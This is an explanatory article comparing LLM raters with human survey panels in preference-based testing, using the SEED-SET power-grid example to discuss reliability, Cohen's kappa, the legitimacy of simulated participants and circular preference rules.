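# LLM Raters and Human Survey Panels in Preference Testing: How Reliable Each Is

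## Testing a system against people's preferences with an AI or a human rater

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone values by asking them questions, often by having them choose the better of two outcomes. After enough answers, an interviewer can estimate how the person weighs, for example, cost against safety. Economists and survey researchers have long put such questions to people, and some engineers and computer scientists now put them to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They describe a stakeholder (a person or group that a system affects or that is responsible for it) and ask the model to choose on that stakeholder's behalf. An LLM used this way is called an LLM rater, and a group of people who answer the questions in a survey is called a human panel.

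Some automated systems make decisions that help some people at the expense of others. No instrument measures whether such a decision is fair, so testers have to ask a human or an AI rater, and the result depends on which rater they choose and how well that rater answers.

### The power-grid test

Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the defence company Saab, describe a test of this kind in *SEED-SET*, presented at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. SEED-SET searches for the situations that bear most on a given stakeholder's values, so that people can examine them before anyone deploys the system, but it does not judge whether the system is ethical.

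The team's main example is an electricity grid, a standard test network that power engineers use. It has 30 buses, which are junctions where lines meet generators or customers. A plan specifies whether to install small local equipment, such as solar inverters and batteries, at each of 20 sites. It also sets 20 limits on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no lasting work but supports the voltage. Each plan therefore has 40 numbers. The yes-or-no placements alone allow just over a million combinations, too many to try one by one.

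In the experiment, the software searches directly through plans for where the equipment goes, and each plan is a test scenario. The developers introduce the example as a check on an automated planner, but the experiment has no separate planner. Their fire-rescue example is closer to a usual test, because the software varies the layout of a neighbourhood and a simulated drone has to decide which buildings to spray with retardant and which to inspect further.

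A simulator computes how power would flow under each grid plan and reduces the result to four outcomes:

- Voltage fairness is high when all junctions receive similar voltage.
- Cost combines the price of the installations with the price of providing reactive power.
- Priority coverage is high when the plan serves rural and underserved junctions well.
- Resilience is high when voltages stay within safe limits even if demand shifts or a line fails.

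No plan does best on all four. More equipment reaches more underserved junctions, and it also costs more.

### One round of the test

A run begins with the rater judging ten random pairs of plans. In each later round, the software proposes two plans, and the simulator computes four outcomes for each. The rater sees only the two sets of four numbers, not the plans, and answers "1" or "2". The software then records the new results, updates its statistical models and uses them to choose the next pair.

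The grid experiment used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, as the rater. The prompt explained the task and the four measures, gave the two sets of numbers, and stated the stakeholder's priorities in plain words, in this case coverage first and cost second.

This kind of question, in which the rater picks one of two outcomes, is called a pairwise comparison. The rater doesn't have to put a number on fairness, which has no agreed scale. But each answer carries little information, because a choice of "plan 1" doesn't show whether the rater found plan 1 slightly better or far better.

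To learn from answers that carry so little information, the software uses two models. One predicts the four outcomes from the 40 numbers in a plan, and the other predicts how much the rater would like those outcomes. Both are Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a best guess for each untried case and a measure of how uncertain that guess is. Parashar and colleagues split the task this way because stakeholders judge a grid by what it does for them, and because four numbers are much easier to learn from than 40. A rival method that tried to learn preferences directly from the plans did fairly well on a small 5-bus network but failed on the 30-bus one.

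The preference model is an estimate of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the preferred outcome always has the higher one. A simple utility function for the grid is coverage minus half the cost. Suppose one plan has a coverage of 8 and a cost of 10, and another has a coverage of 6 and a cost of 4. Their utilities are 3 and 4, so a rater with this utility function picks the second plan. The software receives only the rater's choices, not the utilities. From many choices between plans, it estimates how much coverage the rater would give up to save a unit of cost.

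This inference requires the rater to have a utility function. Someone who prefers plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A does not have one, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Parashar and colleagues state this requirement as an assumption that users report their true preferences and that the criterion behind those preferences stays fixed. The model allows for random error in single answers, but a rater whose standards drift during the session breaks the assumption.

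The remaining step is the choice of the next pair. The software gives each candidate plan a score with three terms and looks for the pair that scores highest. In simplified notation, with x for the plan, y for its outcomes and z for the utility of those outcomes, the score is

V(x) = I(x; y) + I(y; z) + E[z]

The letter I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity would reveal about another, and E for an expected value.

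The first term is larger for plans whose outcomes the software cannot yet predict well. For each of the four outcomes it adds ½ log(1 + σ²/η²), where σ is the uncertainty of the prediction and η is a fixed noise level, so an outcome predicted with certainty adds nothing. The second term is larger for plans on which the rater's view is hard to predict. It is highest near the boundary between outcomes the rater seems to favour and outcomes the rater seems to reject, because an answer there gives the software the most information about the stakeholder's values. The third term is larger for plans that the rater will probably like, given the answers so far.

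The first two terms thus send the search toward unfamiliar cases, while the third, the preference term, keeps it near what the stakeholder appears to want. When the developers tested the parts separately in the fire-rescue example, the two information terms alone did worst, the preference term alone did better, and the full rule did best.

Two of the three terms depend directly on the rater's earlier answers, so a careless answer does more damage here than in a questionnaire with a fixed list of questions. It distorts the estimate of the utility function, and the distorted estimate then changes which plans the rater sees next.

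### What the developers claim

Parashar and colleagues report that SEED-SET produced up to twice as many optimal test cases as competing methods and covered the space of possible cases 1.25 times as well. Because the stakeholders exist only in prompts, nobody knows their true preferences, so the developers wrote a scoring formula to match each prompt. In the grid test, it was the formula above, coverage minus half the cost. On their project page, *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, they count a case as optimal if its score is in the top tenth. The figures are good evidence that the search finds what the prompt describes, but they are not evidence of whether a real regulator or a rural customer would have picked the same plans.

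The search also settles on different plans when the prompt describes a different stakeholder. It chose plans with high coverage and high cost for a stakeholder who cared mainly about coverage, and cheap plans with poor coverage for one who cared mainly about cost. Parashar and colleagues' conference slides show more of these prompt-described stakeholders, including market operators who want low cost and policymakers who want fairness and coverage.

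The paper gives practical reasons for using an LLM: human experts can answer only a limited number of comparisons, they are expensive, and unbiased ones are hard to find in little-studied fields. The developers make a stronger argument on the project page, where they write that LLMs respond much faster than people, "do not face decision fatigue" and "do not suffer from self-inconsistency". Decision fatigue means making worse choices after having made many, and self-inconsistency means answering the same question differently on different occasions. Parashar similarly said in MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* (2026) that a human evaluator can tire and become inconsistent after "hundreds or thousands of scenarios".

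The claims about human and LLM raters could both be wrong. People may tire less than the developers suppose, or only after more questions than a test requires. An LLM doesn't tire, but it may still give different answers to the same question. The developers checked the robustness of the LLM's ratings using different models, prompts and settings. They also concede in the paper that LLM raters can be sensitive to wording and context, and that someone has to keep checking their judgements against human values.

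On the project page, the developers also call the framework "evaluator-agnostic" and say that a tester can replace the LLM with a survey of people without changing anything else. They name utility commissioners, community representatives and engineers as possible raters.

This is correct as a description of the software, since the loop takes a 1 or a 2 and runs the same way whoever supplies it. But the loop might arrive at different plans with a human rater, and the team has no data on that so far. Parashar and colleagues state in their ethics statement that the work involved no crowdsourcing or research with human subjects. One of their checks uses records of real travellers' choices, but an LLM did the rating there too.

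According to MIT News, the researchers have not yet run a user study to test whether the scenarios help with real decision-making. Such a study would be worthwhile, but even a positive result might not show whether the LLM answers as officials would. Officials could find the scenarios useful even if they would have answered half the comparisons differently.

### What a utility commissioner does

Utility commissioners are the most senior decision-makers on the developers' list. Each US state has a commission that regulates its utilities, such as electricity, gas and water companies, and the commissioners decide its cases. The Maine Public Utilities Commission, for example, regulates about 430 companies and districts, according to its *How the Commission Works*.

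Commissions are best known for their role in electricity prices. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, wrote in July 2026 that they set rates and decide which expenses a utility may pass on to its customers and how much profit it should make. They also have a say in which technologies utilities pursue. Canary Media's *Voters in 9 states will pick the people overseeing their power bills* (2026) also lists power plant construction among their responsibilities. After a storm or a major outage, a commission may hold hearings on whether the utility responded reasonably.

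Charles Hua of the nonprofit PowerLines estimates that about 200 commissioners nationwide oversee more than $200 billion a year, in *The Little-Known 'Supreme Court Justices' Who Decide Your Electricity Rates* (2025), Naked Capitalism's reprint of a Yale Climate Connections interview. The governor or, less often, the legislature appoints them in about 40 states, and voters elect them in about ten. Minnesota's governor appoints its five commissioners to six-year terms, according to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *About the PUC*.

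Commissioners would bring relevant experience to a choice between two grid plans, because the trade-offs in the grid test are close to the ones they face at work. They have always had to weigh safety, affordability and reliability, and RMI, an American energy research group, notes that policymakers and the public increasingly ask them to consider resilience and equity too.

According to *Serving the Public Interest*, from the national association of regulators (NARUC), commissions work much like courts. Commissioners hear the parties and must balance the rights and needs of everyone a case affects, so they do not act simply as advocates for the consumer. They may not discuss an open case outside the hearing room. A SEED-SET comparison, however, gives them eight numbers, with no testimony and no chance to ask where the numbers came from. Some commissioners might also decline to rate a plan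 that resembled a pending case. The country has about 200 commissioners, so even an excellent response rate would yield a small panel.

### Reliability, validity and two ways to measure agreement

"Reliable" has a narrower meaning in measurement than in everyday speech. Reliability is how consistently a rater answers a repeated question. Validity is how well the answers reflect the preferences they are supposed to measure.

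A rater can be reliable without being valid. For example, an LLM told to answer as a community advocate who cares most about underserved areas might pick the cheaper plan every time. Its answers would be perfectly reliable but useless for this purpose. Repeating the questions would never expose the fault, but comparing its answers with real advocates' choices could. Low reliability also limits validity, because a rater whose answers are largely random cannot track anyone's preferences closely. Averaging many answers from an erratic rater can raise that limit if the errors are random rather than biased in one direction.

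The developers' claims about fatigue and self-inconsistency are mostly about reliability. Evidence for them does not support the developers' claim that an LLM can stand in for a stakeholder, which is about validity.

A convenient measure of reliability in pairwise comparisons is the flip rate. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines it as one minus the share of the most frequent answer:

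flip rate = 1 − (count of the most frequent answer ÷ number of repetitions)

The flip rate is the share of a rater's answers to a repeated question that differ from its most frequent answer. If a rater answers the same question 50 times and picks plan 1 in 43 of them, its flip rate is 14%. A rater that never changes its answer has a flip rate of 0%. With two possible answers, the highest possible flip rate is 50%, which is what one would expect from tossing a coin. Yagubyan also let the raters declare a tie, and with this third answer the flip rate can go above 50%.

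The flip rate can make a rater look more reliable than it is. At a flip rate of 14%, two independent runs of the same question disagree about 24% of the time, because either run may produce the rarer answer. The flip rate also compares a rater only with itself, so the LLM that always picks the cheaper plan would have a flip rate of 0%.

For agreement between two different raters, the obvious measure is the percentage of questions on which they give the same answer. That percentage can be high for a dull reason. If both raters choose the cheaper plan most of the time, they will often coincide even when neither one's choice in a particular case tells you anything about the other's. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would give and divides it by the most that it could have been:

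kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that a commissioner and an LLM each judge the same 100 pairs of plans, and each picks the cheaper plan 80 times. They both pick the cheaper plan in 72 pairs and the more expensive one in 12, so they agree on 84%. If their choices were independent, they would still both pick the cheaper plan in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and the more expensive one in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. If each had picked the cheaper plan only half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

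A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance can be large. When Yagubyan had two OpenAI models judge the same 29 tasks, the models agreed on 76% of them, but kappa was only 0.51.

Researchers disagree on how high a kappa has to be. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, a study of tumour images, follows a common convention that treats 0.6 or more as substantial agreement. On McHugh's stricter scale, which appears in *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, a statistical commentary on a kidney-disease study, 0.40 to 0.59 is weak and strong agreement requires 0.80. A fixed threshold is of limited use for preferences, because people who hold the same job may want different things. It is more informative to compare the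 LLM's kappa with the kappa between two members of the group it is supposed to represent. If an LLM reaches 0.5 with each of two grid engineers, it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other when their own kappa is 0.5, but it is a poor substitute for them when their kappa is 0.8.

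## Three views on who should do the rating

If an LLM agreed with grid engineers as closely as the engineers agree with one another, some researchers would see little reason to keep asking the engineers. Others would still want to ask people, especially those who live with the results, because they think a preference test should do more than predict answers. A third group would let the LLM do most of the rating and have a smaller number of people check it. Several researchers accept parts of more than one view.

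### The case for LLM raters

Arguments about who should do the rating usually start from the scarcity of people's time. Parashar and colleagues make this point about experts, and others often make it too. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed thirteen papers and reports and three commercial products that explored replacing human participants with AI. The motives mentioned included speed or scale in fourteen of the sixteen, cost in eight, more diverse data in eight, and protecting people from harm in six, for example in research on what to say to someone who is suicidal. Agnew and colleagues oppose replacing participants, but they grant that these motives are serious. Money is short in the social sciences, and a cheap substitute would be especially useful to researchers outside the large technology companies.

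The scarcity of human raters matters more in an adaptive test. A survey firm can send a fixed questionnaire to a thousand people at once, but SEED-SET can't choose its next pair until the rater has judged the last one, so a human rater would have to stay available for the whole run. Each stakeholder needs a separate run, and Parashar and colleagues also repeated every experiment five times from different random starts.

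A tester can also write the stakeholder's criteria into the prompt, where anyone can read and dispute them, whereas a human rater's criteria are much harder to inspect. In the grid test, GPT-4o's instructions were to compare coverage first and, if the two coverage scores were within 0.5, to choose the cheaper plan. Fairness and resilience did not count.

A few lines of code could apply a rule this exact, so there is little need for an LLM. The rule can also produce circular preferences, which no utility function fits exactly. For example, plan A might have a coverage of 8.0 and a cost of 10, plan B 7.6 and 8, and plan C 7.2 and 6. B beats A and C beats B, because the coverage in each pair is close and the cheaper plan wins. But A beats C, because their coverage differs by 0.8. A person following the same rule would have the same problem, so the example doesn't favor human raters, but it does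 suggest that writing down a stakeholder's criteria is harder than it sounds.

LLMs are more useful when the criteria are loose. In another run, Parashar and colleagues listed the priorities of four groups. Policymakers and community advocates cared about fairness and coverage, utility operators about resilience and cost, and market operators only about cost. They then asked the LLM to prefer plans that balanced the four groups' values fairly. They argue that no handwritten formula could capture preferences like these. When they removed cost from the utility operators' list, the search moved to plans with better coverage and higher costs, as one would hope. But nobody had told the LLM how much each group should count, and this is the kind of judgement the opposing camp least wants to leave to an LLM.

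Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) make a more modest proposal in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*. They work on multi-criteria decision models, which help a local government compare climate policies that do well on some goals and badly on others. The core of such a model is a table that scores each policy on each criterion, such as health or convenience. A standard formula turns the scores into a ranking of the policies.

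Bina and colleagues argue that governments underuse these models because building one takes specialist knowledge and a lot of input from busy officials, who are often sceptical of a tool they haven't seen yet. So they have GPT-4 fill in the table, which gives officials and residents a first draft that is, in the team's words, "not stupid" and that they can revise as they learn more. A government under extreme time pressure could use the draft almost unchanged. But the team suggests that policymakers should perhaps not judge a policy's effect on well-being without consulting the public.

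### How an LLM proxy questions a bidder

In SEED-SET, the stakeholder exists only in the prompt. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which the LLM represents a real person and can ask that person questions.

Their setting is the combinatorial auction, in which people bid on bundles of items because an item's value may depend on what comes with it. A stylus, for example, is worth little without a tablet. Six items make 64 possible bundles, counting the empty one, and few bidders would want to price them all. A proxy is a program that bids on a bidder's behalf. It is meant to learn enough about the bidder's preferences to bid well without asking about every bundle.

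The proxy keeps a list of bundles with a value for each. It treats any other bundle as worth the same as the most valuable listed bundle inside it:

v(b) = the highest v(b′) among listed bundles b′ contained in b

If the list has a tablet at $200 and headphones at $100, the pair counts as $200 until the bidder gives it a separate value.

In each round, the auctioneer collects the lists, works out who should get what and at which prices, and asks every proxy whether its bidder is satisfied. If every bidder is satisfied, the auction ends. Otherwise, the proxies of the unsatisfied bidders find out more and update their lists.

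An older kind of proxy uses no LLM and asks only two kinds of question. It asks what a bundle is worth to the bidder (a value question), or whether the bidder would prefer a different bundle to the one named at given prices (a demand question). If the bidder prefers a different bundle, the proxy asks for its value, then removes one item at a time and asks for the value again to find out which items matter. This method learns the bidder's values exactly if the bidder answers consistently, but it takes many questions.

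The most effective LLM proxy for the early rounds begins with an open question in plain language. If a bidder at a farmers' market replies that he only likes red fruit, the LLM can infer that a banana adds nothing to any bundle, which the older proxy would have had to ask about. The LLM uses the conversation so far to estimate a value for every bundle the bidder has not priced. The proxy reports only 75% of each estimate, because an overestimate could push prices up or leave the bidder paying too much. It reports the values the bidder has stated unchanged.

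Huang and colleagues also built a hybrid that uses the LLM's guesses to speed up the early rounds. After ten rounds, it switches to the older method and shrinks the remaining estimates by 5% a round, to about 36% of their starting level after 20 more rounds. The bidder's own answers still determine the outcome.

In simulated auctions, the proxy with the open question reached 75% of the best possible total value after two exchanges with each bidder, while the older proxy needed ten. The older proxy was slightly faster at learning a bidder's values exactly. The bidders were also LLMs, and the team leaves tests with people to future work. The results therefore show that the proxy can fill in preferences that an LLM has expressed, but people may describe what they want less clearly.

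Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, did work with people. They asked 781 online workers to write a short description of the tasks they liked and had an LLM turn each description into a utility function. They compare such a description to a program. Someone who loves crisp, tart fruit and avoids pits has in effect ranked every fruit, including ones that nobody has asked about yet. Rusak and colleagues argue that people have neither the time nor the patience for long comparisons. When they asked the same workers to rank 50 tasks, many put their favourites in order and left most of the others in the random order they started in. (Manning and Horton have a financial interest in a company that uses generative AI for research.)

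The description and the auction proxy both depend on what a person has said, so they support a narrower claim than the SEED-SET developers make. An LLM may be good at extending someone's stated preferences to new cases but poor at guessing the preferences of a regulator whom nobody has interviewed. Even for the narrower use, *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an LLM proxy for assigning students to courses, calls for careful testing before adoption.

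### The case for asking people

The Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, doesn't use AI to report what the public thinks. In Pew's *Q&A* on the future of polling (2026), Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods and innovation, says one reason is that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree. Kennedy adds that AI may become better at imitating people's answers, but that Pew would still object, because the point of polls is to give the public a voice by asking real people for their views.

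Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, explain why the guesses might be wrong. LLMs learn from text that rarely identifies its author, and when a passage mentions a group, such as people with impaired vision, the writer is often not a member. An LLM told to speak as a person with impaired vision may therefore answer as a sighted person imagines such a person would. One LLM given this role began its opinion on immigration by saying that it might not be able to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". Wang and colleagues call this problem misportrayal. They also describe a second problem, flattening, which arises because training rewards a model for producing the most likely text. This favours the typical answer over the range of answers that a group's members would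 give.

They expect both problems to persist in newer models if developers keep training them in the same way. Their tests date from 2023 and used models that are now old, so this prediction depends more on their argument about training than on their measurements. They make no claim about models that learn in other ways, such as from text labeled with its authors' identities.

Misportrayal may matter less when the task is narrow. When Wang and colleagues asked for judgements on a given text, such as whether a message was toxic, naming a group made little difference to the LLM's answers, and they found no misportrayal. SEED-SET's prompts also spell out what a stakeholder cares about, which leaves less room for stereotypes than just telling the LLM to speak as a rural customer. But the prompt itself may misportray a group if, for example, a tester writes that community advocates care about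 fairness and coverage without having asked any.

### The argument from legitimacy

Agnew and colleagues raise several objections to LLM raters that better models might remove: LLMs make things up, their picture of public opinion dates from their training, and they represent minority views poorly. The paper's other objections would apply even if a model predicted everyone's answers correctly.

Agnew and colleagues take two aims from the planning scholar Arnstein's classic account of participation. One is representation, which means that a process reflects participants' interests and responds to them. The other is inclusion, which means that participants hold some of the power. An LLM offers representation only in a weak sense, because the people whose writing went into it cannot correct it when it gets them wrong or when their views change. It offers no inclusion. Human participants can refuse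 to answer, withdraw, complain, or take their concerns to a regulator or a journalist, and a developer who replaces them with an LLM no longer has to deal with these responses. Agnew and colleagues find this especially troubling when the aim is to add "diversity" by simulating groups that researchers have a history of excluding.

They also argue that researchers understand participants partly by imagining themselves in the same position. If an alien wandered into a laboratory and nudged the mouse, recording a 2 on a seven-point preference scale, the researcher would have a data point but little reason to think it expressed a preference. They argue that the same doubt applies to a "1" or a "2" from an LLM.

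*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) applies similar reasoning to government. Decisions about who gets what involve competing values and disagreements about what a society owes its members, and democratic debate exists to bring these into the open. When officials take the answer from a simulation, the question starts to look technical. Authority then moves from accountable officials to the people who built and commissioned the model, and anyone who can't examine the model has to defer to it. The paper adds that a provisional result can come to be treated as fact once it enters the policy record, because officials may use it as the baseline for later models.

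They don't call for a ban on simulations, but they want affected communities to help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, to check the model against their own experience, and to have a formal way of contesting the results. They count any difference between the model's output and a community's account as a failure of the model. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) similarly argues against letting simulated participants stand in for a public in policy decisions. It uses survey data from a South Korean public deliberation on two nuclear reactors.

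The SEED-SET article *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?* reasonably replies that "the judgement itself remains with humans". An LLM that chooses which plans officials look at takes less of the decision away from the public than one that chooses which plan gets built. It still has some influence, though, because nobody can object to a plan that the search never finds.

The argument from legitimacy also counts against the human panel that SEED-SET would use. Replacing the LLM with a survey would bring in real people's preferences without giving those people much power. Residents who answer "1" or "2" to choose between two sets of numbers have no say in which four outcomes the simulator computes or in what happens to the results. Luo and colleagues would call that consultation at best, and they ask for participants who can shape the terms of the process.

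The argument also doesn't apply equally to everyone on the developers' list of possible raters. It is strongest for community representatives, who speak for people with a stake in the outcome. Commissioners have legal authority over many such decisions, and an LLM's forecast of their choices has no such authority. Engineers are on the list mainly for their expertise, so the loss of their voice would be a much smaller objection if an LLM could reproduce their judgements accurately.

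### LLMs for volume, people for calibration

Many researchers who see promise in LLM raters would keep people as the standard. In *Large Language Models*, a framework for using LLMs in economic research, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) treat an LLM's answer as a measurement of what a person would have answered. LLM answers can safely replace human ones only if that measurement has no error on the survey being run, and they cite many cases where it has errors. They recommend also asking at least some real people the same questions, so that simulated respondents "amplify, rather than fully replace," human ones.

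The LLM answers the thousands of questions that nobody has time to ask people, and people answer a sample of the same questions. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how far off the LLM is and allows a statistical correction. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) describes one such approach, the Mixed Subjects Design, which treats the human answers as the gold standard and the LLM's predictions as potentially useful extra information. The paper also argues that researchers should establish which properties a simulated sample needs for its intended use, and that plausible-looking answers are not a reason to accept one.

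Human answers cost more than LLM answers, so researchers also have to decide how to divide them among questions. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) treats this as a budgeting problem. An LLM answers every question in a new survey. The researcher then uses older surveys that have both human and LLM answers to decide how many people to ask about each question.

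Other projects start with data from people and use LLMs to extend that data. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) does this with people's stated preferences between policy proposals. The polling company Gallup builds simulated respondents from in-depth interviews with members of its American panel, whom it recruits by random sampling. It says it hopes to "deepen, not replace" its understanding of people.

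Some critics of LLM raters accept uses like these. Wang and colleagues think LLMs can be used in pilot studies and other work where the models supplement human participants. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of public consultation in urban planning, notes that a simulated audience can suggest questions the public might ask, such as what a project will cost, although nobody has shown that such audiences reproduce the breadth of real preferences.

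Calibration has its own drawbacks. It requires a human panel, so it helps little when the tester turned to an LLM because no suitable experts were available. In an adaptive test, the human answers must arrive during the run, because by the end the LLM's mistakes will already have influenced which plans the search examined. Anyone who accepts the argument from legitimacy can also object that a calibration sample uses people as a measuring instrument and gives them no more power than an ordinary survey does.

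### The questions that divide the camps

Part of this disagreement is about values, and experiments won't settle that part. Someone who believes that residents have a right to be heard won't give up that belief because an LLM predicts their answers well. But each camp also relies on factual claims that researchers can test.

The case for LLM raters assumes that replacing a human panel with an LLM changes the results little or not at all. If both led the search to the same plans, the LLM would be the obvious choice for finding test cases because it is cheaper. The developers' term "evaluator-agnostic" describes only the software, so it doesn't establish that the plans would be the same. The case against human raters also assumes that people tire within the length of a realistic test and that LLMs answer more consistently than people do.

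The last assumption is in some doubt. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same practical complaint as the SEED-SET developers, that asking patients, healthcare providers and managers for their priorities is slow and hard to repeat. But it concludes that LLM-generated preferences need an audit before anyone relies on them, partly because the choices in its tests depended largely on which option came first.

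Their audit checks the LLM for internal consistency, and they note that it doesn't measure agreement with human stakeholders. That agreement matters to all three camps, and it may differ between the public and specialists such as commissioners and engineers. An LLM that predicts the average voter's preferences fairly well could still misjudge how an engineer would trade cost against resilience.

Those who favor asking people also assume that a panel consists of real people who read the questions. Kennedy warns that surveys open to anyone attract respondents who rush through for the money, and AI now makes it easy to fake answers in bulk. A careless or fraudulent panel would neither represent the public nor give the tester useful data. It would do even more damage to a calibrated test, because that test would correct the LLM's answers to match the panel's.

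## What changes when people replace the model in the same test

Parashar and colleagues, who developed SEED-SET, say that a tester can replace the LLM with a survey of people and leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged. The code may well run as before, but outsiders couldn't check this as of June 2026, when the project page still listed the code as "To be released soon". The question shown to raters would have to change, though, and an answer of "1" or "2" would then mean something different.

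### The question behind each answer

In the grid test, the LLM has to apply a written rule rather than say which plan it likes. The rule compares plans on coverage first, then on cost if their coverage scores are within 0.5 of each other. In the conference slides of Parashar and colleagues, the question to the rater begins "According to the provided criteria". Every pair of plans therefore has a correct answer that anyone with the prompt could check by hand.

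A person who sees the same eight numbers and has to say which plan is better reports their own preference, so there is no answer key. They may care about resilience, which is not part of the rule, or think that a difference of 0.3 in coverage is large.

A tester could also give people the written rule. Their answers would then show how carefully they apply it, which would allow a fair comparison with the LLM. But checking whether 0.6 is within 0.5 of 1.0 takes only arithmetic, so the test wouldn't need people with special expertise, such as utility commissioners.

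The prompts for the other experiments would be even harder to reuse with people. In the fire-rescue test, Parashar and colleagues told the LLM that a more difficult scenario is "more preferred" and that difficulty means more damage. This suits testers looking for hard cases, but people who saw only the outcomes and the question "Which do you prefer?" would probably choose the one with less damage, which would steer the search toward the easiest neighbourhoods. In the traffic-routing test, the LLM had to favour long routes close to schools and crowds, also to stress the system. In the check against travel records, the LLM was given data on 12 travellers and judged which of two profiles was more likely to prefer flying, so it was predicting other people's preferences.

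The order of the work might have to change as well. SEED-SET takes its model of a rater's choices from earlier preference-learning research, which Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022) also use in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*. Lin's team had a human decision-maker in mind, so they put the questions into short, uninterrupted sessions and included questions about outcomes the software had only predicted. This avoids wasting people's time while an experiment finishes between answers. SEED-SET runs the simulator before every question. Parashar and colleagues report that SEED-SET beat four variants of Lin's method on the small 5-bus network, but their rater was an LLM, whose time isn't wasted by waiting. With human raters, the delay may not matter much for a quick power-flow calculation, but it would for a slow simulation.

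### A rule that no utility function fits

The coverage-then-cost rule can lead in a circle, as an earlier example showed. The example below applies the developers' own scoring formula, which gives a different result from the rule. It is derived from the published prompt and did not occur in the experiments.

| Plan | Coverage | Cost | Coverage minus half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3 | −0.5 |
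| B | 0.6 | 2 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | −0.3 |

Under the rule, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, which is the same kind of circle as before.

An LLM that gave these three answers would have made no mistake, but the preference model would still fit them poorly. Each plan has one win and one loss, so when the preference model is fitted to these answers alone, it gives all three plans the same utility. It then assigns every answer a probability of 50%, as if the rater had tossed a coin.

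The scoring formula ranks the plans C, B, A, which matches the rule on every pair except A and C. The formula always values a unit of coverage at two units of cost, whereas the rule favors a plan with 0.6 more coverage whatever it costs, and rejects one with 0.4 more coverage if the other plan costs any less. Coverage is described as a share of delivered power, which suggests that it runs from 0 to 1. If so, the rule's threshold is half the scale, and cost would decide about three quarters of the comparisons between plans whose coverage is spread evenly, which is odd for a stakeholder who is supposed to put coverage first.

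Parashar and colleagues also checked the formula against TrueSkill, a rating system for video-game players. They treated each sampled plan as a player and had the LLM decide which plan won each match. The ratings followed roughly the same trends as the formula on both grid networks, so the mismatch may do little harm to the general direction of the search. But TrueSkill also gives each player a single number, so it can't represent a cycle either.

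In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means that the most important feature decides first, as the first letter does in a dictionary, and "semiorder" means that small differences count as ties. In his example, an employer hires the applicant with the higher IQ score unless the two scores are within 3 points, in which case the employer hires the more experienced applicant. This rule is sensible because IQ scores are imprecise, but it can produce the same circle.

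Replacing 0.5 with another threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Tversky considered people who compare two options one feature at a time, turn each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add these up. He proved that with three or more features, such choices avoid cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) only if every advantage is proportional to the difference. With two features the condition is looser, but both differences must still be converted in the same way. The prompt violates this condition because it sets a threshold for coverage but not for cost.

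Tversky also showed that some people choose in this way. He offered students five gambles in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. A black sector on a disc showed the chance of winning, so neighbouring gambles looked much alike. After a first session, eight of 18 students seemed likely to make circular choices, and six of those eight did so over five weekly sessions. They chose the bigger prize when the odds of two gambles were similar and the better odds when they were far apart. In a second experiment, on college admissions, none of the participants realised that their choices were circular. One said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere," after seeing the record.

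Tversky chose his participants and designed his options to bring out circular preferences, so his results are weak evidence of how common such preferences are. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reexamined his data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argued that there is still no unambiguous evidence of circular preferences in individuals. Birnbaum (2010) ran four new studies and found that most people combine the features of an option, and that very few show the circular preferences predicted by one variant of Tversky's rule.

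A human panel might suit the software better than the LLM in this respect, because people who weigh coverage against cost have something close to a utility function, which the written rule in the prompt lacks. A tester who wants to keep the LLM could fix the prompt by stating an exchange rate, for example that one unit of coverage is worth two units of cost.

### How much noise the model expects

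People don't always give the same answer to the same question, and the preference model allows for that. It uses what statisticians call a probit model:

P(the rater picks plan 1) = Φ((h1 − h2) ÷ (√2 λ))

Here h1 and h2 are the utilities of the two plans. The formula describes a rater who misjudges each utility by a random error of typical size λ and picks the plan whose utility seems higher. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and 2 becomes 98%. The √2 appears because each comparison involves two errors, one per plan, as the derivation in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) shows. Parashar and colleagues say they extend the same assumptions to LLM raters.

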